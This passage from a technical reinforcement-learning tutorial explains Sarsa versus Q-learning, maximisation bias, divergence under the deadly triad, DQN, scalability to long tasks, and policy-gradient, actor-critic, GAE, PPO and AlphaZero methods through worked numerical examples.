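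The shortest route goes up one cell, along the edge of the cliff and down to the goal, for a return of −13. Q-learning learns the values of this route. But the agent makes random moves while it trains, and beside the cliff each step has a 2.5 per cent chance (0.1 × 1/4) of being a random move over the edge. Over ten such cells, the agent falls in a little more than a fifth of crossings. Sarsa learns to go round through the upper part of the grid. The longest such detour, along the top row, takes only four extra steps.

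During training, Sarsa's runs settle at a total reward of about −25 and Q-learning's at about −50, even though Q-learning learns the better route.

The two algorithms learn different paths because their targets differ in one term. When the agent steps to a cell beside the cliff, Q-learning's target contains the value of the best next action, which is to continue safely along the edge. Sarsa's target contains the value of the action the agent actually takes next, which one time in forty is a step off the cliff. Averaged over many visits, this risk lowers the value of each cell on the edge by about 2.5, and the total over the whole edge is far more than the reward lost by taking the detour.

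Which policy is preferable depends on what happens after training. If the random moves stop, Q-learning's route returns −13 and the detour is a waste of steps. If something like them persists, say because a robot's motors are unreliable, the detour is the right choice. Should the designer shrink ε gradually towards 0 during training, both algorithms end up on the edge. (The same difference affects how each algorithm responds to an operator who sometimes interrupts it.)

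Expected Sarsa did best of the three here at every step size tested. All the randomness in this task comes from the policy, and Expected Sarsa averages it out, so it can use a step size of 1 without harm. Sarsa does well in the long run only with small step sizes, which make it learn slowly at first.

### Overestimation

Taking the maximum over estimates can overstate the true maximum, even when the values are stored in a table. Suppose two actions are both truly worth 0, and the agent's estimate of each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two is +1 unless both are −1, which happens one time in four, so its average is (3 × 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. With ten such actions, the average of the maximum is 0.998.

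Q-learning uses this maximum in its target, so noise in the estimates creates an upward bias. Bootstrapping then passes the bias to earlier states. This *maximisation bias* also affects Sarsa, because an ε-greedy policy usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

Sutton and Barto built a small task in which the bias leads to bad choices. Every run starts in state A. Going right ends the run with a reward of 0. Going left gives 0 and leads to state B, where each of many actions ends the run with a random reward that has a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so going left is worse on average. At first, Q-learning goes left much more often than right, because the highest of its noisy estimates for B's actions is usually positive. Even after long training, it goes left about 10 per cent of the time, when exploration alone would account for 5 per cent.

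The cause is that the same data both select the action and estimate its value. An action that looks best partly through luck keeps the benefit of that luck in its estimate. *Double Q-learning* separates the two jobs by learning two tables from different steps. It tosses a coin at each step to decide which table to update. For the first table, the rule is

$$Q_1(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q_1(S_t,A_t) + \alpha\,\bigl[R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q_2\bigl(S_{t+1}, \arg\max_a Q_1(S_{t+1},a)\bigr) - Q_1(S_t,A_t)\bigr]$$

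Here "arg max" means the action with the largest estimate. The action comes from the first table and its value from the second. In the example with two worthless actions, whichever action has the larger estimate in the first table, its estimate in the second is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the target averages 0. In the task with A and B, double Q-learning showed almost no sign of the bias.

The method doubles the memory required but not the computation per step. It can also underestimate the maximum value. If one action is better than the others, noise in the first table will sometimes select a worse one, so the target is on average below the true maximum.

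To check for overestimation, a practitioner can run the greedy policy without exploration from a sample of states and compare the discounted returns with the estimates for those states. If the values are overestimated, most estimates will exceed the returns instead of falling on both sides of them. Some overestimates can be spotted without this test because they exceed the highest possible return. No room in the corridor can be worth more than 1, and if rewards are at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, no state can be worth more than 100. The average TD error is a poor warning sign because it compares one estimate with another, and both may be too high by a similar amount.

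### Divergence

Estimates can also grow without limit when they come from a network or a weighted sum of features, which shares its weights among states. This can't happen in a table under the conditions of the convergence theorem, but most large tasks have too many states for a table.

Sutton and Barto's smallest example has two states and a single weight, w. The estimate for the first state is w, and the estimate for the second is 2w. The first state always leads to the second with a reward of 0. All true values are 0, so w = 0 would be exactly right. Suppose w starts at 10, with γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 20 = 18, the TD error is 8, and w rises to 10.8. But the same change has raised the second state's estimate from 20 to 21.6, so the next TD error is 8.64, which is larger than before. In general, each update of the first state gives

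$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(\gamma \cdot 2w - w) = \bigl(1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\bigr)\,w = 1.08\,w$$

After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value. A smaller step size only slows the growth, because the multiplier exceeds 1 for any positive step size when γ is above 0.5.

Three ingredients have to come together for this to happen: *function approximation* (states share weights), bootstrapping, and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call them the *deadly triad*. The off-policy part is that the agent updates the first state again and again without updating the second. That can occur if the policy that gathers the data leaves the second state by an action that the learned policy would never take, so that the step teaches nothing about the learned policy. Removing any one ingredient stops the growth:

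| Version of the example | Effect on w |
|---|---|
| All three ingredients | multiplied by 1.08 at each update |
| On-policy data: the agent also updates the second state, which ends the run with a reward of 0 | multiplied by 1.08 × 0.6, or 0.65, on each run |
| No bootstrapping: the target is the observed return, 0 | multiplied by 0.9 at each update |
| No shared weight: each state has its own table entry | the first entry settles at 0.9 times the second, which stays where it is |

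The second row shows why on-policy learning is safer. An agent that follows its own policy must experience whatever follows the second state, and if the expected reward doesn't come, the estimate falls.

The two states are only part of a task, but Leemon Baird's 1995 counterexample is a complete one, with seven states, eight weights, γ = 0.99 and a reward of 0 everywhere. One action leads to the seventh state, and the other leads to one of the remaining six at random. The policy that gathers the data picks the second action six times in seven, so it visits all the states equally often, while the policy being evaluated always picks the first. Setting all the weights to 0 gives the correct values, and the feature lists are linearly independent, as Sutton's proof for TD(0) required. The weights still go to infinity at any positive step size. This happens even if the method averages over all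 possible next states instead of sampling one, so random variation is not the cause. The method converges if it updates states in proportion to how often the evaluated policy would visit them.

Similar counterexamples exist for Q-learning. Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning diverged when the data came from an ε-greedy version of its own policy, but they also knew of no proof that it can't.

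Function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are all hard to give up. Large tasks need function approximation, methods without bootstrapping have the drawbacks of Monte Carlo, and methods without off-policy data can't reuse old experience. *Gradient-TD* methods keep all three and change the update to follow the slope of a well-defined error. This gives them much stronger convergence guarantees, but roughly doubles the computation.

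### Deep Q-networks

The deep Q-network (DQN), which DeepMind developed between 2013 and 2015, combined all three ingredients. It used a neural network to estimate Q for Atari games from screen pixels. The 2015 version played 49 games with the same network design and settings, and DeepMind reported scores comparable to those of a professional games tester. It relied on several fixes.

*Experience replay*, already part of the 2013 version, stores the agent's recent steps and trains on random samples of them. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, so training on them in order would fit the network to whatever is currently on the screen. Replay mixes old and new situations and can use each step for many updates. It also makes the data more off-policy, because older versions of the policy produced it. In the two-state example, though, w grew because the agent never updated the second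 state, and storing steps from both states would correct that.

The 2015 version added a *target network*, a copy of the Q-network that computes the targets and is refreshed only once every several thousand updates. Keeping the targets fixed between refreshes slows the feedback but does not remove its cause. Suppose the copy in the two-state example holds a weight of 10. Training only the first state moves w towards 0.9 × 20 = 18. After the refresh the copy holds 18, and w moves towards 0.9 × 36 = 32.4.

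DeepMind also clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which kept errors on a similar scale across games. But clipping makes a reward of 10 equal to a reward of 1,000, so the network no longer learns to prefer the larger one. A later version used an idea from double Q-learning, in which the current network selects the next action and the target network estimates its value. This reduces overestimation but does not eliminate it, because the target network is an older copy of the current one and the two are therefore not independent.

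None of this restores the guarantee that Q-learning has when its values are stored in a table. The evidence that this works is experimental, and anyone training such a network still has to watch for value estimates that exceed the possible maximum or keep rising while the score stays flat.

### Where value-based learning is used

Most of the best-known recent successes of reinforcement learning, which Park (2025) lists in *Q-learning is not yet scalable*, do not use Q-learning. AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero learned board games by combining tree search with training on the final outcomes of games. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, used an on-policy method that trains the policy directly, as do most systems that train language models by reward. Yang and colleagues describe value-based methods and bootstrapping as largely unexplored for language models, although some training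 methods add a critic.

This is weak evidence against Q-learning, because on-policy methods have an advantage in these areas. A computer can easily play another game or write another answer, so throwing away old data does little harm. Park estimates that gathering as many samples on a physical robot as one such language-model training run uses would take more than several months, with a person on hand to reset the robot. Off-policy learning is most useful in cases like this. Park gives the example of a four-legged robot that learned to walk from scratch in 20 minutes of real-world training.

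### Does it scale to long tasks?

Park's claim is about whether an algorithm scales to longer and harder tasks when given more data, computing power and time, not whether it scales to more tasks of the same difficulty. He believes that current Q-learning does not scale to tasks that require more than roughly 100 meaningful decisions. He argues that every target contains an error from bootstrapping, and that these errors accumulate along the chain of updates from the end of the task to its beginning. By contrast, when a language model learns to predict the next word of a text, the target is the actual next word, not an estimate.

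If each target is too high by 0.01 and there is no discounting, the estimate for a state 4,096 steps from the end is too high by about 41. Errors with mixed signs would partly cancel, but the maximum in Q-learning favours positive ones. Discounting with γ = 0.99 limits the total error to 1, but it also shrinks a reward 1,000 steps away to 0.00004 of its size, so the agent hardly takes that reward into account.

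*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation with a simulated combination lock. The lock has a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent one state forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The paper compared an ordinary DQN with one that uses *64-step returns*, where each target contains 64 observed rewards followed by an estimate. For a lock of 4,096 states, this shortens the chain of estimates from 4,096 links to 64.

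As the researchers lengthened the lock from 256 states to 4,096, the ordinary DQN's performance fell faster than the other version's. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the ordinary DQN's estimates were much further from the true values, and the gap grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all. This is the best evidence for Park's explanation, because both versions had the same correct answer to learn and differed mainly in the length of the chain.

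The same researchers then tested simulated robots on four tasks that no published method had come close to solving: rearranging eight cubes, two versions of a button puzzle, and steering a humanoid body through a giant maze. The agents learned *offline*, from fixed records of up to a billion steps, about 1,000 times the usual amount. To make the tasks easier to learn, the researchers gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images. None of the four standard methods they tried solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the eight cubes. Results often levelled off far below full success as the data grew. A network with 591 million parameters (adjustable weights) took eight days to train and did somewhat better on some tasks, but could not master them.

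These failures are less specific to TD learning than the title of Park's essay suggests. One of the four methods only imitates the recorded behaviour, and another learns values without TD. Both failed with the cubes too, although the second did much better than the others in the maze. Park and colleagues have a second explanation that covers such cases. They argue that over a long task, a policy has to represent a very complicated mapping from distant goals to immediate actions, even if it has perfect values to learn from.

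The fixes they tested support both explanations. Using n-step returns in one of the TD methods, with everything else unchanged, substantially improved results on many of the tasks. Splitting the policy in two, with one part choosing a subgoal and the other choosing actions to reach it, helped on a different set of tasks. Without this split, the success rate with the eight cubes stayed at zero. A method called SHARSA makes both changes. It draws several subgoals from a model of the recorded behaviour, picks the one with the highest estimated value, and imitates the recorded actions that lead there. SHARSA and a close variant were the only methods to make real progress on all four tasks, but neither mastered them all.

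An n-step return has a drawback for off-policy learning because it includes rewards that depend on the data-gathering policy's actions. If that policy chooses by coin toss in room 2 of the corridor, a two-step target for room 1 averages 0.63, the value under that policy, whereas Q-learning's one-step target is the optimal 0.81. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their fixes assume the recorded behaviour is close to optimal over short stretches, and that using two levels of policy reduces the accumulation of errors but doesn't eliminate it.

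Critics of the essay have suggested that Q-learning's real problem is that its data cover too few states. The number of states usually grows exponentially with the length of a task, and Q-learning may need good estimates for far more of them than an on-policy method, which only needs estimates for states near those its current policy visits. Poor coverage can't explain the results on the combination lock, where the number of states grows only in proportion to the length and the data cover them evenly. It may still contribute to the failures with eight cubes, since the researchers checked that their data were sufficient only in versions with fewer objects, but SHARSA made progress using the same data.

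Later work has mostly built on Park's diagnosis. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a 2026 blog post, accepts that errors compound along the chain and adopts his distinction between harder tasks and more tasks. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) supports a related point, showing through large-scale experiments that the ranking of algorithms at one amount of data need not hold at another, and that a line of earlier research had drawn wrong conclusions as a result.

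Park (2025), in *RL without TD learning*, has since proposed an off-policy algorithm that replaces TD with divide and conquer, solving a long problem by combining the solutions to shorter ones. If each division halves the length, a task of 1,000 steps takes about ten divisions, whereas one-step TD passes the reward back through 1,000 updates. Park reports that the algorithm scales well to long tasks. As an alternative, he suggests learning a model of the environment from old data and training a policy on-policy inside it, which would make fresh experience easy to collect even for a robot. The difficulty would then be learning an accurate model, because its prediction errors can also build up over a long simulated run.

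## Training a policy directly, and adding a critic

Sarsa and Q-learning choose actions by comparing value estimates. A *policy gradient* method instead adjusts the policy's parameters to increase the expected return, and it can choose an action without a value estimate.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give two reasons to train a policy directly. One is that greedy choice always picks the same action in a given state, while the best policy may be random. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms that look identical. The door is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and a move the wrong way does nothing. An agent that always goes left never gets out of the second room, whereas one that tosses a coin at each step gets out of either room in two steps on average.

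The other reason is that a tiny change in an estimate can reverse a greedy choice. If the estimates in room 2 of the corridor are 0.70 for "on" and 0.69 for "take", lowering the first by 0.02 changes the policy there from always going on to always leaving. With some simple function approximators, Q-learning and Sarsa can switch back and forth like this and never settle on a policy. When a policy is trained directly, a small change in its parameters changes its action probabilities only a little.

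### Deriving the policy gradient

θ denotes the policy's parameters, τ one complete episode, P(τ) the probability of that episode under the policy, and G(τ) its return. The expected return J is the sum of P(τ)G(τ) over all possible episodes. The *gradient* of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to θ raises J fastest. Four steps turn ∇J into a form that a program can estimate.

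1. Only P depends on θ, so ∇J is the sum of G(τ)∇P(τ).
2. By the rules of calculus, ∇P = P∇log P. The sum is therefore the average of G(τ)∇log P(τ) over episodes, and running the policy gives samples of that average.
3. P(τ) is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms do not contain θ, so their gradient is zero and they drop out.
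4. An action cannot affect rewards that came before it, so each action needs only the return that followed it.

The result is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t G_t\, \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Bigr]$$

In words: run the policy, and raise the log-probability of each action it took in proportion to the return that followed. The third step is why the method needs no model of the environment. (With discounting, the exact formula also multiplies the term for time t by γ to the power t. Most implementations leave that factor out.)

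### REINFORCE

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a family of algorithms called REINFORCE. After each episode, the update for every action taken is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G_t - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here b is a *baseline*, an expected return that the algorithm subtracts from the observed one, and it may be 0. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for the three factors in the update: a nonnegative factor (the step size α), the "offset reinforcement" (the return minus b), and the "characteristic eligibility" (the gradient of the log-probability). Williams proved that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of the expected reward.

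Room 2 makes a good test case. Suppose the policy stores one number, a *preference*, for each action, and turns the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{h(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{h(a')}}$$

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 0.5. When an action is sampled, the gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own preference is 1 minus its probability, which is +0.5 here. The gradient with respect to the other action's preference is the negative of that other action's probability, which is −0.5 here.

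The agent samples "take" and receives 0.5. With a step size of 1 and no baseline, the preference for "take" rises by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the preference for "on" falls by 0.25. The probability of "take" rises to 0.62, although "take" is the worse action.

If the baseline is the room's value under this policy, 0.7, the same reward is 0.2 below expectation. The preference for "take" therefore falls by 0.1, the preference for "on" rises by 0.1, and the probability of "take" drops to 0.45.

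| Action sampled | Return | Probability of "take" afterwards, no baseline | Probability of "take" afterwards, baseline 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "take" | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| "on" | 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

With a baseline, the update depends on how the reward compares with what the policy was already getting. A positive reward can therefore weaken the behaviour that produced it, and a reward of −1 strengthens an action in a state where the expected reward was −3.

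An action can also gain probability without being tried. In the table, when the agent samples "take" with the baseline, "on" rises to 0.55 only because the probabilities have to add up to 1. A third, useless action in the room would also gain from the fall of "take". The algorithm has no evidence about an action until the policy samples it, so an action the policy never samples is never directly reinforced, however large its reward would have been. In a neural network, its probability can also move because updates in other states change the shared weights.

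A milder form of this problem occurs if an action is rare. When the probability of "on" is 0.01, the average update to the preferences is about a twenty-fifth of what it is at 0.5, because the agent rarely sees the larger return.

### Why a baseline does no harm

The two columns of the table have the same average effect. Without a baseline, the preference for "on" rises by 0.9 relative to "take" if the agent samples "on" and falls by 0.5 if it samples "take", for an average gain of 0.2. With the baseline, it rises by 0.2 whichever action the agent samples.

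This holds for any baseline that does not depend on the action. Its average contribution to the update in a state is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0 and the baseline cancels out of the expected gradient. The baseline does change the variance, and in room 2 a baseline of 0.7 removes it completely.

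Variance can make a policy settle on the wrong action, as well as slow learning down. One of the oldest algorithms in Williams's family adjusts the probability itself instead of a preference. After every reward, it moves the sampled action's probability a fraction of the remaining distance to 1, equal to α times the reward. With α at 1 and no baseline, repeatedly choosing "take" in room 2 raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.75, then to 0.875, and so on. The chance that an agent picks "take" on every visit for ever is 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × …, or about 29 per cent, so more than a quarter of runs end with the wrong action even though the average update raises the probability of "on". The softmax version is less prone to this because its steps shrink faster as a probability nears 1. A baseline between 0.5 and 0.9 removes the cause, since sampling either action then raises the probability of "on".

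Williams had no theory for choosing among such baselines. A common choice was a running average of recent rewards, which greatly sped up learning in experiments. Using the value of the state as the baseline does not always give the least variance. If the policy already chooses "on" 90 per cent of the time, room 2 is worth 0.86, but the baseline that makes both samples give the same update, leaving no variance, is 0.54. Williams reports that simulations with a variance-minimising baseline learned only slightly faster than those with the average reward, and the variance-minimising baseline is harder to estimate. In language-model training, the baseline is often the average score of several answers to the same prompt.

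REINFORCE also handles actions that are real numbers, such as the force on a joint. The policy outputs the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve and draws the action from it. If an action does better than the baseline, the mean moves towards it. The standard deviation shrinks if the action lay within one standard deviation of the mean, and grows if it lay further out. The policy therefore learns how widely to explore as well as which actions to explore around. Q-learning is harder to apply here, because finding the maximum of Q over infinitely many forces is an optimisation problem in itself.

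REINFORCE's main weakness is crude credit assignment. A player who wins a game of a hundred moves may have blundered on move 40, and the algorithm makes that move more likely along with the rest. The blunder lowers the average return, but this shows up only over many games. Williams found the version for whole episodes especially slow.

### The policy gradient theorem

Changing a policy in one state also changes which states the agent visits afterwards, and it might seem that the gradient would have to account for this. The *policy gradient theorem*, which Sutton and colleagues proved for general tasks, shows that no separate term is necessary:

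$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s)\, Q_\pi(s, a)$$

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits discounted. The formula contains the gradient of the action probabilities but not the gradient of d.

The corridor example agrees with the theorem. Let p be the probability of "on" in room 2. The expected return from room 1 is 0.9 × (0.9p + 0.5(1 − p)), which grows by 0.36 per unit of p. In the theorem, room 2 has weight 0.9 because the agent reaches it one step after the start, and its two action values differ by 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the result is also 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. Raising p also sends the agent to room 3 more often, but the action value of "on" already includes the rewards that follow from there.

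REINFORCE uses the observed return in place of Q. A learned estimate is better, and the theorem allows one provided that its errors do not bias the gradient. Sutton and colleagues showed that the errors do not bias it if the estimate is built from the same quantities that appear in the gradient of the log-probability. Such an estimate averages to zero over the policy's actions in each state, so it approximates the advantage rather than Q. They proved that learning with this kind of estimate, and with suitably shrinking step sizes, converges to a policy that no small change improves. This was the first such proof for policies and value estimates with general function approximators. It assumes that the estimate is fully refitted after every policy change, whereas practical methods change the policy again before the fitting is finished. It also leaves open whether a quite different policy would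 be far better.

### Actor and critic

An *actor-critic* method trains two things at once. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned value function, and its TD error tells the actor which actions to strengthen. After each step, the critic makes its TD(0) update, and the actor learns from the same TD error:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\delta_t\, \nabla \log \pi(A_t \mid S_t)$$

Here β is the actor's step size. A positive error means the step turned out better than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its prediction and the actor makes the action more likely.

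The design goes back to *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983), which used it to balance a pole hinged to a movable cart by pushing the cart. The system's only training signal arrived when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of its track, which might be long after the push that caused the failure. One adaptive element chose the pushes, and another, the "adaptive critic", learned to predict failure. When a push made failure look more likely, the critic penalized it immediately.

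Suppose the critic in the corridor has the correct values for the coin-tossing policy, 0.63, 0.7 and 1. If the agent chooses "on" in room 2, the TD error is 0.9 × 1 − 0.7 = +0.2, and if it chooses "take", the error is 0.5 − 0.7 = −0.2. These errors equal the advantages of the two actions. In general, when the critic's values are correct, the average TD error after an action equals that action's advantage.

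The step from room 1 to room 2 has an error of 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.63 = 0. Even with a baseline of 0.63 in room 1, REINFORCE would have given that step a credit of +0.18 or −0.18, depending on how the coin later fell in room 2. With a critic, the whole difference is credited to the choice that caused it.

A wrong critic can mislead the actor, though. Suppose all its estimates start at 0. Choosing "on" in room 2 then has a TD error of 0, since the critic values room 3 at 0, while "take" has an error of +0.5. The actor therefore learns to leave early. This continues until the critic's value for room 3 passes 0.56, when 0.9 times that value exceeds 0.5. With a step size of 0.5, two visits to room 3 are enough, but these visits become rarer as the actor learns to leave early.

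Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, consider this kind of bias worse than variance. More samples can compensate for variance, but a biased estimate can lead the policy to a solution that is not even a local optimum, however much data there is.

Authors use the word "critic" differently. *Being Actor-Critic* quotes a passage in which Sutton and Barto do not call a learned value function a critic if it serves only as a baseline for REINFORCE. Such a baseline cannot bias the update, because it cancels on average even when it is inaccurate. They use "critic" only for a value function that is used for bootstrapping. Many other authors use the word for any learned value function that evaluates the policy's actions.

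Bhatnagar, Sutton and colleagues (2007) proved in *Natural-Gradient Actor-Critic Algorithms* that four complete actor-critic algorithms converge. In each, the critic learns by TD while the actor follows a gradient.

### Generalized advantage estimation

REINFORCE with a baseline waits for the whole return, and the basic actor-critic method uses one reward and an estimate. *Generalized advantage estimation* (GAE) covers everything in between:

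$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

This is the sum that TD(λ) uses to correct a value, used here to judge an action. At λ = 0, it reduces to the TD error of that step. At λ = 1, it is the full return minus the critic's value for the starting state.

Two situations in the corridor show what λ trades off. In the first, the critic correctly values room 2 at 0.7 but wrongly values room 3 at 0.5, and the agent chooses "on" in room 2. The TD errors of its last two steps are −0.25 and +0.5, so the estimated advantage is −0.25 + 0.45λ. In the second, the critic values every room correctly, and λ controls how much the coin toss in room 2 affects the estimated advantage of the step out of room 1.

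| λ | "On" in room 2, critic wrong about room 3 (true advantage +0.2) | Step out of room 1, critic right (true advantage 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | +0.09 or −0.09 |
| 0.95 | +0.18 | +0.17 or −0.17 |
| 1 | +0.20 | +0.18 or −0.18 |

When λ is low, the critic's errors carry over into the actor's updates and can even reverse the sign of an update, while a high λ adds noise from later events.

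Schulman and colleagues also use the discount factor γ to reduce variance, in tasks where the aim is to maximize the undiscounted sum of rewards. Lowering γ biases the gradient even when the critic is perfect, whereas lowering λ biases it only when the critic is inaccurate. In room 2, for example, a γ of 0.4 makes "take" look better, although "on" collects more reward. At γ = 0.99, the estimator gives little weight to effects that arrive much more than 100 steps after an action. In their experiments the best λ was well below the best γ, and they suggest that this is because lowering λ introduces much less bias.

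Each TD error in the formula can also be read as the ordinary reward plus a difference between two value estimates. Adding such a difference to the rewards is called *reward shaping*. It leaves the advantages of all actions unchanged but makes their effects appear in earlier rewards. With an accurate critic, going on from room 2 gives a shaped reward of +0.2 immediately and 0 afterwards, whereas the plain rewards were 0 and then 1. GAE discounts the shaped rewards more steeply, by γλ, which loses little if most of an action's effect appears early.

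Schulman and colleagues used this estimator to train simulated two-legged and four-legged robots to run, and a two-legged one to stand up from lying on the ground. The networks received joint positions and speeds and output the forces directly. The two-legged tasks took the equivalent of one to two weeks of real time.

### PPO: reusing data without changing too much

The policy gradient is an average over actions that the current policy samples. After one update, the data come from a slightly older policy, so strictly speaking they have to be thrown away. That is wasteful, but taking more steps on the same data is dangerous. If a batch contains "on" with an estimated advantage of +0.2, repeated steps keep pushing its probability towards 1, even if the estimate was mostly noise.

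A standard correction, *importance sampling*, weights each sample by how much more likely it is under the new policy than under the old one. The weight of a whole episode is the product of the weights of its actions. If the new policy is 1.3 times as likely to take each of twenty actions, the episode's weight is about 190, and a few such episodes dominate the average.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the weight for one action at a time and limits what the update can gain from changing it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, define the ratio ρ as the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and maximise

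$$L = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\bigr)\bigr]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of that range. If ε is 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

Suppose the policy has raised "on" in room 2 from 0.5 to 0.65 since it gathered the data, a ratio of 1.3. The advantage is +0.2. The unclipped term is 1.3 × 0.2 = 0.26, the clipped term is 1.2 × 0.2 = 0.24, and the objective takes the smaller, 0.24. That number stays the same if the ratio rises further, so this sample no longer pushes the probability up. The other cases work out as follows:

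| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | What the sample does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +0.2 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | nothing |
| 1.3 | −0.2 | −0.26 | −0.24 | −0.26 | pushes the probability down |
| 0.7 | +0.2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.14 | pushes the probability up |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.16 | nothing |

A sample stops counting only when the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the sample would push it. If the policy has moved the wrong way, perhaps because other samples changed the shared weights, the sample still counts in full. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the resulting objective as a pessimistic bound, since it leaves out excessive improvements but includes changes for the worse.

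The ratio can leave the range despite clipping. *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020) derives a gradient that is zero for the two idle cases in the table, so those samples don't pull the policy back, and a large step or the influence of other samples can move the ratio further out.

The limit is also proportional to the action's current probability. An action with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 in one round before its samples stop contributing to the gradient, but an action at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. At that rate it would need about 22 rounds to reach 0.5, so PPO is slow to adopt a good action that the policy rarely tries.

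One round of PPO runs the policy for a fixed number of steps, usually in many copies of the environment, computes advantages with GAE, and then makes several passes over the data. If the actor and critic share a network, the objective also includes the critic's squared error. It may also include a bonus for *entropy*, the randomness of the policy, to keep the policy exploring. Yang and colleagues still class PPO as on-policy because it discards the data after each round.

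The original experiments compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of a million steps on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the version without clipping or any other limit averaged −0.39. One task, a running robot, made that average negative, so it exaggerates how badly the unlimited version did on the others. The best alternative to clipping, which penalised the difference between the old and new policies and adjusted the penalty automatically, averaged 0.74. The experimenters tuned ε on the same seven tasks, so the 0.08 gap is weak evidence that clipping beats a penalty, but the evidence for having some limit is much stronger.

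On 49 Atari games, PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 games. For the score at the end of training, PPO led in 19 games and ACER, a more complicated actor-critic method that also learns from stored experience, led in 28. Much of PPO's popularity comes from its simplicity, because it can be implemented by changing a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program.

### Policy and value networks that guide a search

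PPO needs its critic only while training the policy. Game programs have used both a policy network and a critic to guide a search when choosing a move.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016, had a policy network and a value network. The policy network first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. A copy of it then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, using REINFORCE-style updates. The value network learned to predict the winner from a position by training on games the improved copy played against itself.

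During a game, AlphaGo chose its moves by using both networks to search a tree of possible continuations. The policy network guided which moves the search examined. To evaluate the positions those moves led to, AlphaGo combined the value network's estimates with the results of quick simulated games played to the end.

AlphaZero, which followed in 2017 and also learned chess and shogi, used no human games and no quick simulations. It had a single network with two outputs, one for the policy and one for the value. At each point in the tree it explored the move with the highest value of, in simplified form,

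$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

Q is the average value estimate so far for positions reached through that move, P is the move's probability from the policy output, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total number of visits to the current position, and c is a constant. The second term starts large for moves with a high P and shrinks as the search tries them.

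Suppose there are two legal moves. The policy output gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, but the value output puts the chance of winning at 0.4 after the first and 0.55 after the second. The search starts with the first move because its policy probability is higher, but the value estimates then shift most of the visits to the second. With c = 1, the first move has received about 42 per cent of the visits after 100 visits, and only about 16 per cent after 1,000. The program plays the move with the most visits, which is the second.

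AlphaZero trained by playing against itself. After each game, the policy output learned to match the search's visit counts, and the value output learned to predict the final result. In the example, training would lower the policy's probability for the first move from 0.8 towards 0.16, so the next search would start from a better guess.

### Critics in training and critics in use

We can test whether a value function is part of a system's decisions by deleting it and seeing whether the behaviour changes. Deleting the critic after PPO training leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged. AlphaZero's search, however, can't distinguish good positions from bad ones without the value output.

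Some language-model methods are of the second kind, including Q♯, described by Yang and colleagues. It leaves the language model unchanged and trains a separate value network. As the model writes, the method adds the estimated Q of each possible next token to the model's own score for that token. If a model gave the two actions in room 2 equal scores, adding 0.9 for "on" and 0.5 for the other action would make it choose "on" about 60 per cent of the time, and removing the value network would return the odds to even.

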